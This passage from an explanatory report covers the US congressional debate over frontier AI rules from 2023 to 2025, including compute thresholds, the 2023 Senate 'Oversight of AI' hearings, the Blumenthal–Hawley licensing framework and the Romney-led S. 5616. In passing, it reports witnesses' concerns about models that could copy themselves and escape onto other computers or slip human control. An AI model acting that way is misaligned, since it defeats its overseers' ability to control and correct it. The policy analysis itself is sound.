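# Innovation and Guardrails in the US Congress: The Debate over Frontier AI Rules, 2023 to 2025

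## The two arguments and how Congress makes AI law

The United States Congress had written very little law about artificial intelligence when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but it then began to take an interest. Over the next three years, members of both parties proposed rules for the most capable AI systems, and others in both parties resisted them. Some proposals would have required companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model, while others would have stopped the states from enforcing their own AI laws.

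Two arguments ran through the debate. The innovation argument was that binding rules would slow American firms, favour companies big enough to bear the cost, or help China, so Congress should hold back or remove rules. The guardrails argument was that AI can do serious harm and that Congress should impose enforceable duties before it does. Many members preferred to combine the two, arguing that guardrails help innovation because people will not use or trust unsafe AI.

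### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of capability. A statute needs a more precise definition, because a developer about to spend a large sum on a model needs to know whether the law will cover it. Drafters have mostly settled on measuring compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to fit a large body of data. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute has a compute threshold, which in American bills is nearly always 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

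The threshold comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers above it to report to the government. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, it was the first such threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but the same threshold appears in *California SB 53* (2025), a state law that applies it to "foundation models", meaning models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of uses. It also appears in two bills in Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

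How does anyone count to 10^26? The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, describes two methods. One starts from the model. Each time a language model processes a token (a word or fragment of a word), it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six. So for a single pass through the data:

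training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The sum is 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10^26, and the model would fall under the rule. (Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and then only the active ones count.)

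The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach, typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer has all these figures, but outsiders often do not. For the most poorly documented models, including GPT-4, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

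What counts toward a model's training compute is also open to some dispute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not address them. For a model near the threshold, this difference could determine whether the rules apply.

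The case for compute thresholds is that compute is objective, developers can estimate it in advance, and it tracks capability well enough to spare universities and small companies. But the relation between compute and capability keeps changing, so a fixed threshold comes to miss some dangerous models and catch many unremarkable ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms provide the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match an older 10^26-operation model with a sixteenth of the compute and stay well below a threshold set at 10^26. Training budgets are also growing, which pushes ordinary models over the threshold. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February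 2025, as the first model it estimated to be above 10^26. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Drafters have tried two fixes. The first adds a financial test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The second fix lets someone revise the threshold. SB 53 has a state department send the legislature recommended changes every year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress votes for it. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but never lower it, which can reduce the number of models covered but cannot bring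 in capable models below the threshold.

### Framing and its four parts

Members who disagreed about AI rules often agreed on the facts but differed over which to put first. Political scientists call this framing. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, gave the standard definition in *Framing* (1993), where he wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, so as to promote a particular reading of it. A full frame contains a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news, the problem was certain foreign civil wars, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was a charge of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

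Framing can change minds without changing any facts. Entman's best evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one in which "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone who heard it, and this applies to every speech in Congress. A speech also need not contain all four parts of a frame.

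Applied to AI, the scheme looks like this.

| | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation argument | America could lose its lead in AI to China | Heavy or conflicting rules, in the style of Europe or of 50 separate states | Innovators deserve freedom until they do harm | Voluntary standards and existing law; fewer rules, or none from the states |
| Guardrails argument | AI could injure people on a large scale | Companies release products quickly and bear little of the damage | Firms should not decide alone what risks the public runs | Enforceable duties, such as licences, tests, audits and liability |
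| Combined argument | People and businesses hold back from AI they do not trust | Missing or unclear rules | Safety and progress support each other | Common standards, testing and disclosure |

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made nearly all of the first row's argument in the opening minutes of a hearing in May 2025. According to the transcript *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025), published by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he warned that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. He then offered Congress a choice between "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe", and recommended the "light touch" of the 1990s. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, objects more bluntly to treating developers as "guilty until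 proven innocent" of harms that have not happened.

People were already making the combined argument in September 2023, when two Senate committees held AI hearings in the same week. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reports that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, defended privacy rules by saying they would "grow our modern AI-enabled economy". Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade group for software companies, wanted Congress to require firms to assess and reduce the risks of their systems because this would bring "clarity and predictability".

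Both sides can accept most of the first column. A senator can fear both China and a dangerous model, and Cruz himself has said of speeding up AI and managing its risks that "we must do both". The disagreement is over causes, and over whether a remedy follows from them. Fear of China, for instance, could equally justify public research spending or tighter chip export controls. It justifies fewer rules only if rules are slowing American firms down. The combined argument has a different weakness, because its appeal to trust can justify remedies as different as a voluntary standard and a licence.

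The arguments also cross party lines. Hawley, one of the Senate's firmest advocates of guardrails, is a Republican. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said of the technology executives at Cruz's hearing, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

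### Two histories: social media and the early internet

Since nobody could point to a record of regulating frontier models, members argued from the last two technologies they remembered.

Advocates of guardrails had in mind the example of social media. Congress never passed a general law on what platforms may do with users' data or what they must do about harmful content. In 1996, before the large platforms existed, it had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts there. A person defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. Its defenders credit it with making sites built on users' posts possible. Critics in both parties say it removed the companies' main reason to prevent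 harm. Because the protection applies to information that "another" party provides, it is unclear whether it covers text that a company's own chatbot composes.

At a hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", as Gizmodo reported in *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. That September, Hawley called the record "nearly an unmitigated disaster". Technology executives replied that AI was different because companies like Microsoft had the will to fix faults within hours or days. Hawley pointed out that such fixes come after the fact and depend on trusting the companies to make them. Blumenthal worried that AI would be harder to control once it was in wide use. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it offers much less guidance on what to do, because Congress never tried a rule for social media and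 so cannot know which one would have worked.

Advocates of light regulation pointed to the 1990s as a precedent. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead". Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and, where they had to act, to keep the law predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. The policy consisted of this report and a directive telling the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles, as the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) shows, although Cruz has described it as an executive order that Clinton "signed into law". Congress also passed internet laws, not all of them deregulatory. In 1998 it limited what websites could collect from children under 13 and barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access.

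The 1997 framework supports the innovation argument less fully than it seems to. It warns that people who do not believe their data are safe "are unlikely to use the Internet on a routine basis for commerce", and it calls privacy essential if they are to feel comfortable doing business there. The combined argument sees the same problem, but the administration favored the innovation argument's remedy, hoping that industry would mostly regulate itself. The two histories also share a statute, the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Cruz holds it up as the model of wise restraint, and it included the Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230.

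### From bill to law

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee based on its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills get neither. A bill that the committee approves still needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. Both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next Congress to try again.

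The hardest step in the Senate is usually ending debate, which takes 60 of 100 votes. Neither party has held that many seats since 2010. A budget procedure called reconciliation lets a bill pass with a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes. In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Leaders can also attach a contested measure to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

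How Congress treats an AI bill depends heavily on which committee receives it. The Senate Judiciary Committee deals with courts, crime, competition and civil liability, so it tends to treat AI as a question of who did wrong and who can sue. The Commerce Committee deals with industry, science and communications. It oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but is not a regulator. The hearings of September 2023 show the difference fairly well. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Judiciary that AI needed "strong bright-line rules" and outright bans on the most dangerous uses, while much of the discussion at Commerce concerned NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The R Street Institute draws a starker contrast between a Judiciary hearing on rules in May 2023 and the Commerce hearing on "winning the AI race" in May 2025.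 But party control changed in the two years between those hearings, so the choice of committee explains only part of the contrast.

Sponsors cannot simply choose the committee most likely to support their bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had led the Judiciary subcommittee that held the 2023 hearings, yet the Senate referred their 2025 bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

Unless Congress acts, each state may write its own AI law, and critics call the result a patchwork. The R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, though most state bills, like most federal ones, never become law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, Congress can displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal statute may set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. It may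 also forbid state rules without replacing them with federal ones, and much of the debate has been about this last option.

How much state law a preemption bill would block depends on its wording. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would have left in place state laws on models already in use. For example, a state could not have told a company how to test a model in training, but could still have punished it if its chatbot harmed a child.

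Party control changed once in these years, in January 2025.

| | 2023–2024 (118th Congress) | 2025–2026 (119th Congress) |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Joe Biden, Democrat | Donald Trump, Republican |
| Senate | Democratic, 51–49 | Republican, 53–47 |
| House | Republican, narrowly | Republican, narrowly |
| Senate majority leader | Chuck Schumer | John Thune |
| Senate Commerce chair | Maria Cantwell | Ted Cruz |
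| Senate Judiciary chair | Dick Durbin | Chuck Grassley |

The Democratic figure includes independents who sat with the party. In the first period, an ordinary AI bill needed votes from at least nine Republican senators and had to pass a Republican House. In the second, Republicans held both chambers and the presidency and could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, but they still needed seven Democratic senators for any other bill.

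## Licensing frontier models: two Senate proposals, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 several senators and the head of the best-known AI company proposed licensing the most capable AI models. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's permission before it builds or releases a covered model, much as anyone in the United States needs a federal agency's approval before running a nuclear reactor or selling a new drug.

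Two groups of senators proposed licensing frontier models. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a broad framework in September 2023. A second group, led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a much narrower bill in December 2024. Neither proposal reached a committee vote.

### The hearing of May 2023

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of its six "Oversight of AI" hearings on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was the senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches. After the recording, he said that "Sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation." He called them the way to lead the world in technology while promoting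 democratic values, and warned that without public trust "we may well lose both". Most of the safeguards he listed were milder than a licence. Companies would test their systems, disclose known risks, give researchers access and pay for the harm they caused, and Congress would ban a few extreme uses.

Hawley wondered whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us". He thought the answer depended partly on Congress. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, later saw a problem with nuclear comparisons because the federal government had been involved in nuclear research from the start, whereas private companies were building AI. He also noted that a US agency would have no control over AI arriving from abroad.

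The three witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a critic of the industry. Altman proposed licensing in his opening statement and gave details under questioning. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded proposals for reform in plain English, Altman described an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

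Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that compute was the easiest way to decide which models would need a licence, though Congress would have to keep adjusting the threshold, lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a threshold based on capability, which is harder to write but more accurate. Asked for examples, he gave a model that could manipulate a person's beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. A law based on the first example would be very different from one based on the second. Earlier in the same hearing, Altman had named the ability of existing models to persuade and manipulate as one of his greatest concerns, so a persuasion test might have covered products already on sale. Yet he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems to come, not for what models could do in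 2023.

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the senator most enthusiastic about licensing. He said that a company cannot build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and that the threat of losing a licence gives it a reason to behave, and Altman agreed.

Instead of licensing, Montgomery said IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's effects, test it for bias and attest that they had done so. An employer that used a model to screen job applicants would therefore have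 legal duties, but the company that built the model would not need permission to build it.

Hirono saw a weakness in regulating AI by use: a general-purpose model has no single use, and the same tool can write a joke or help with an election fraud. That is the best reason for regulating the model itself, since its developer releases it once and other people find the harmful uses later. Later in the morning, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence, and she agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers.

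Marcus based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why a system's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside experts would review that case before the system reached roughly 100 million people. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it.

### Doubts about a new agency

Hawley objected that regulators "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Under his proposal, Congress would create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, and would allow class actions. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law is poorly suited to harms such as mass misinformation, where no single falsehood causes the harm. Hawley replied that the threat of lawsuits would be enough, and asked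 how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion.

Lawsuits and licences work best against different harms. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, such as an engineered epidemic. A licence is required before any harm occurs, but licensing works only if officials know what to look for.

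Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He added that for every success in regulation, one could think of five failures. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool so vast. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush in anyway and damage it. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, also doubted Congress's ability, but he argued that because legislators could not keep up with technology, they absolutely had to have an agency that could.

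By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal had decided that "we need some kind of regulatory agency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) for that day. He wanted the agency to write rules and fund research on countermeasures. He also adopted Hawley's remedy of private lawsuits, arguing that they would be a good check on an agency that industry had captured.

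At the July hearing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Some of the steps require knowledge that nobody can find in textbooks or through a search engine. Anthropic had studied the problem with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". From this, Amodei extrapolated a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years. This was a company's summary of its own research, and the forecast went well beyond what the tools could then do. But the warning gave a licensing agency something specific to test for, which talk of misinformation and lost jobs had not.

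Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government security experts. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage. Developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely, which created the risk. He said regulation would be "a rubber stamp" without money for better measurement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing but thought no agency could match the industry's resources. According to figures he had seen, start-ups trying to build human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He proposed making the companies spend their own money on safety. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the government would order it off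 the market until the company could show that the violation would never happen again. A company that did not understand its system well enough to show this could go out of business.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators published their framework in September 2023. It is an outline with five pillars, each a paragraph long. A public archive of AI laws and proposals reproduces the text as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

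The licensing pillar would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. Both would have to register with a new, independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would need working programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture. State attorneys general might share in enforcement. The licence would depend mainly on how a company worked. The outline contains no test that a particular model must pass, and it doesn't say whether every new model would need a new licence.

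The liability pillar was close to what Hawley had proposed in May. It would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue an AI company whose systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other recognised harms. Congress would also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a separate bill to do this before the July hearing. Congress would directly prohibit some harms that were already appearing, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.

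Under the national security pillar, export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency pillar would require developers to disclose essential facts about their training data and their models' accuracy, limits and safety. It would also give people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, require watermarks or similar markings on deepfakes, and set up a public database of models and incidents. Under the last pillar, which covers consumers and children, people would receive notice and could ask for human review when an AI system made an important decision about them. Consumers could control how AI systems use their personal data, and there would be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

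The framework does not define "sophisticated", set a deadline for deciding on a licence, or specify grounds for refusal or penalties, all of which a bill would need. Blumenthal called it a blueprint and invited criticism at the hearing of 12 September, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

At that hearing Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and an independent agency to issue them. In his written testimony, which Microsoft published in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, was less enthusiastic. He pointed out that existing law already governs many uses of AI in the sectors where they occur, though he accepted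 that high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that nobody thinks rules for airline and drug safety remove the need for rules on cars or medical devices. The analogy is strong for dangers that fall outside every existing sector, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon. It is weaker for the many cases Dally had in mind, such as a hospital putting a model into a medical device, where the rules for medical devices already apply.

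### The moat, open models and China

A recurring objection to licensing was that it would protect the leading companies, which could bear the cost, from new rivals that could not. Altman raised it himself when Welch asked about the perils of an agency. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, researchers and open-source projects should have room to work. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture. He said Congress might appear to act while only imposing so much burden "that only the big players can do it".

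The threshold Altman had described to Ossoff resolves much of the objection, because a company that can spend $100 million on training a model can probably afford the paperwork. A three-month wait would still hurt a firm with one product more than it would hurt Google. The framework, however, had no size threshold. Its category of high-risk uses would have covered small facial-recognition companies as well as large ones, so the objection is stronger against the framework than against Altman's proposal.

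Several senators thought the industry was already too concentrated. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Altman whether it was dangerous that so few companies could build the leading models. Altman saw dangers but also a benefit, because there would be fewer companies to watch closely. This may be true, but it is unlikely to have reassured Booker, since a regulator that finds a few companies easier to supervise has some reason to keep the number small.

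Open models were harder to fit into a licensing scheme. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can no longer monitor how people use the copies or take them back. Altman did not want to slow the open-source community down. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who testified in July, wanted governments to stop further open releases of the largest models. He argued that training such a model cost around $100 million, but anyone could then retrain it very cheaply for a task such as trolling. Exempting open models would leave out the releases that nobody can recall, but requiring developers to keep control of their models might end open release at the frontier. The framework did not settle which approach to take. Dally argued that it was too late to choose, because many models and tools were already open and "the AI genie is already out of the bottle".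 That argument applies only to existing models, and a government could still decide how to treat future ones.

The third worry, which Altman had put first in his answer to Welch, was that the United States might slow its own industry down while China or somebody else moved faster. Blumenthal partly shared this concern. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he rejected the idea because "the world won't wait".

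Marcus replied that research is different from mass release, and that American laboratories could keep pace with foreign rivals while holding back a new product from release to 100 million users. The companies might answer that sales pay for research. Russell, who had visited Chinese institutions in June 2023, thought people slightly overstated the threat, because Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. His assessment described conditions at that time, so it would have been a risky basis for a permanent law. Amodei's reply was more durable. He said that if the United States secured its supply of chips and kept them from its adversaries, it would have "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead.

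Whether he was right depended on whether AI development had a bottleneck that the United States could control, which the witnesses disputed. Amodei described chips and the machines that make them as bottlenecks, and Altman likewise counted on American power over the chip supply to make international standards workable. Dally testified that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". If there is a bottleneck, the United States can license its own developers and still hold others back, but otherwise a licence binds only Americans. Everyone who testified on this had an interest in the answer, since Nvidia stood to lose sales from export controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain if foreign competitors could not buy chips.

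Supporters of licensing sometimes denied that it would hinder innovation. Russell said there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because a system that harms people is not good AI. That is a fair definition of a good product, but licensing also delays harmless systems. Blumenthal argued that such goals "will not stifle innovation", citing the promises of security testing and some transparency that seven companies had made at the White House in July 2023. But in the same speech he called those promises "unspecific and unenforceable", which makes them weak evidence of how a strict rule would affect innovation.

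### Why no licensing bill followed

Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn the licensing pillar into a bill in that Congress. The hearings suggest two reasons, though this is partly inference. First, Hawley had always been less keen on an agency than Blumenthal. He trusted courts more than regulators, and the bill they did introduce together was about liability. Second, the outline had won early praise by leaving the hardest choices open, and it would have lost some supporters if the senators had defined a covered model or set a rule for open releases.

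Votes for licensing were also hard to find in a divided Congress, and the Senate's leaders were already busy with their own process. *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that the September hearing was one day before the first of the Senate's AI forums. Industry support did not last either. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he spoke against requiring companies to get approval before release. The frontier-model bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 required a government evaluation instead of a licence.

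Another explanation is that the industry had shaped how senators thought about AI before they wrote any proposals. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings, held in 2023 and 2024. The later hearings dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and former employees of AI companies. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines in 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into themes, noting the assumptions that speakers shared.

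Leach found three recurring assumptions. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman had told the senators that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second was that AI is inevitable and nobody can realistically stop or slow it. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation belongs to other countries' systems. Coons, for example, worried about Chinese AI that reinforced the values of the Communist Party and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. In Leach's view, these assumptions made stricter rules look impossible or even un-American, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

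The themes certainly appear in the transcripts, but the study is weaker evidence for how they came to be there. Leach appears to have done all the coding herself, and she reports no check by a second reader. She gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme came up. She also writes as a critic of the industry and went looking for understandings that served its interests, so it is less surprising that she found them. The paper is inconsistent about the number of people who testified, giving 21 in one place but describing industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants" in another. It also wrongly assigns a remark of Dally's to the first hearing, where he was not a witness.

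A shared phrase also does not show who influenced whom. Leach pairs Dally's genie metaphor with Booker's remark that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", but Booker said it in May, four months before Dally testified. Her account also fits the proposed pause much better than licensing, because senators treated a pause as hopeless but did not see a licence that way. Blumenthal, whom she describes as unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power, spent the summer arguing for a body that could refuse them permission to operate, and Altman had already asked for such a body.

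### Licensing as national security

In April 2024 Romney, the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King published a framework limited to the most extreme risks of AI. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them in introducing the bill that grew out of it, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024 as the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

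The bill covers a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The model must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be accessible to users in the United States, which is odd because the bill concerns models that have not been released yet. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition, but only Congress could make them.

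The threshold alone made the 2024 bill much narrower than the 2023 framework. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. The bill probably covered no model on the market when it was introduced, since Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above the threshold, was released two months later.

The bill also covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and it would have forbidden the government to demand tests for anything else. It did not address bias, privacy, deepfakes, children or jobs. Nor did it include the private lawsuits that Hawley had wanted or mention Section 230. Developers would have had to test for the danger that most worried Bengio and Russell, an AI system that escapes human control, only where it had some bearing on the listed weapons or on cyberattacks.

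A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would do the reviewing. Its head, a Senate-confirmed under secretary, would need experience in national security. The Energy Department, the National Security Agency and at least six other agencies would each lend the office staff for a year or more, and it could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay. These provisions partly address Blumenthal's complaint about expertise. The office's authorised budget would be $50 million, about what investors were putting into advanced AI every four hours, by Russell's figure of $10 billion a month.

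While training a model, developers would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find faults) and protect the model's parameters from theft, in line with federal cybersecurity standards.

1. The developer runs an evaluation that the office has designed. It measures how far the model raises the risk above a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to any covered model.
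2. The developer sends the office the results and a written notice that it intends to deploy the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It decides whether the developer has done enough to keep the model from producing dangerous outputs.
4. If the answer is no, the under secretary may prohibit deployment and must explain why. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has its own limit of 90 days.

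The baseline includes everything a person could do with smaller models, so it rises as those models improve. A frontier model could therefore become easier to approve over time even if it had become more dangerous, because the free alternatives had become more dangerous too.

Strictly speaking, the bill creates a veto rather than a licence. The under secretary "may" review a model but does not have to, and a model that the office never reviews can go on sale without approval. The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait during a review, although the department could have set a waiting period by regulation. It also includes no express power to recall a model after release, a power that Altman, Marcus and Russell had all wanted in some form. The bill is clearer than the framework on open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes releasing a model as open source, so the office could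 block an open release before anyone could download the model.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking any requirement of the act carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill also covered hardware. Owners would have to report any data centre whose theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. Running at 40 percent of that capacity, such a centre would need 29 days to reach the 10^26 threshold. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious ones. Amodei had described hardware as a bottleneck, and the bill's sponsors evidently agreed.

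The two proposals differed most in where they saw the threat. In 2023 Hawley had spoken of massive companies that threatened to become "a total law unto themselves". In S. 5616 the threat comes from terrorists and hostile states who might misuse what American companies build, and the findings cite the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The bill also says that the government should address extreme risks while making sure that the domestic industry can "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", and that new requirements should not shut out new entrants. These aims reflect the objections that licensing would help China and protect established companies from competition. The sponsors' press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, said the bill dealt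 "exclusively" with national security.

Presenting the bill this way let senators who feared China support a rule for American companies without calling those companies reckless, and it brought together two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. But there was no time to find out how many others it would persuade. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists its introduction as the only action. Fifteen days after the introduction, the Congress ended, the bill expired and Romney retired. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, had expected this. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the bill in the group's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as "a bipartisan launchpad for action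 next Congress".

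## Schumer's "safe innovation" plan and the 2024 Senate roadmap

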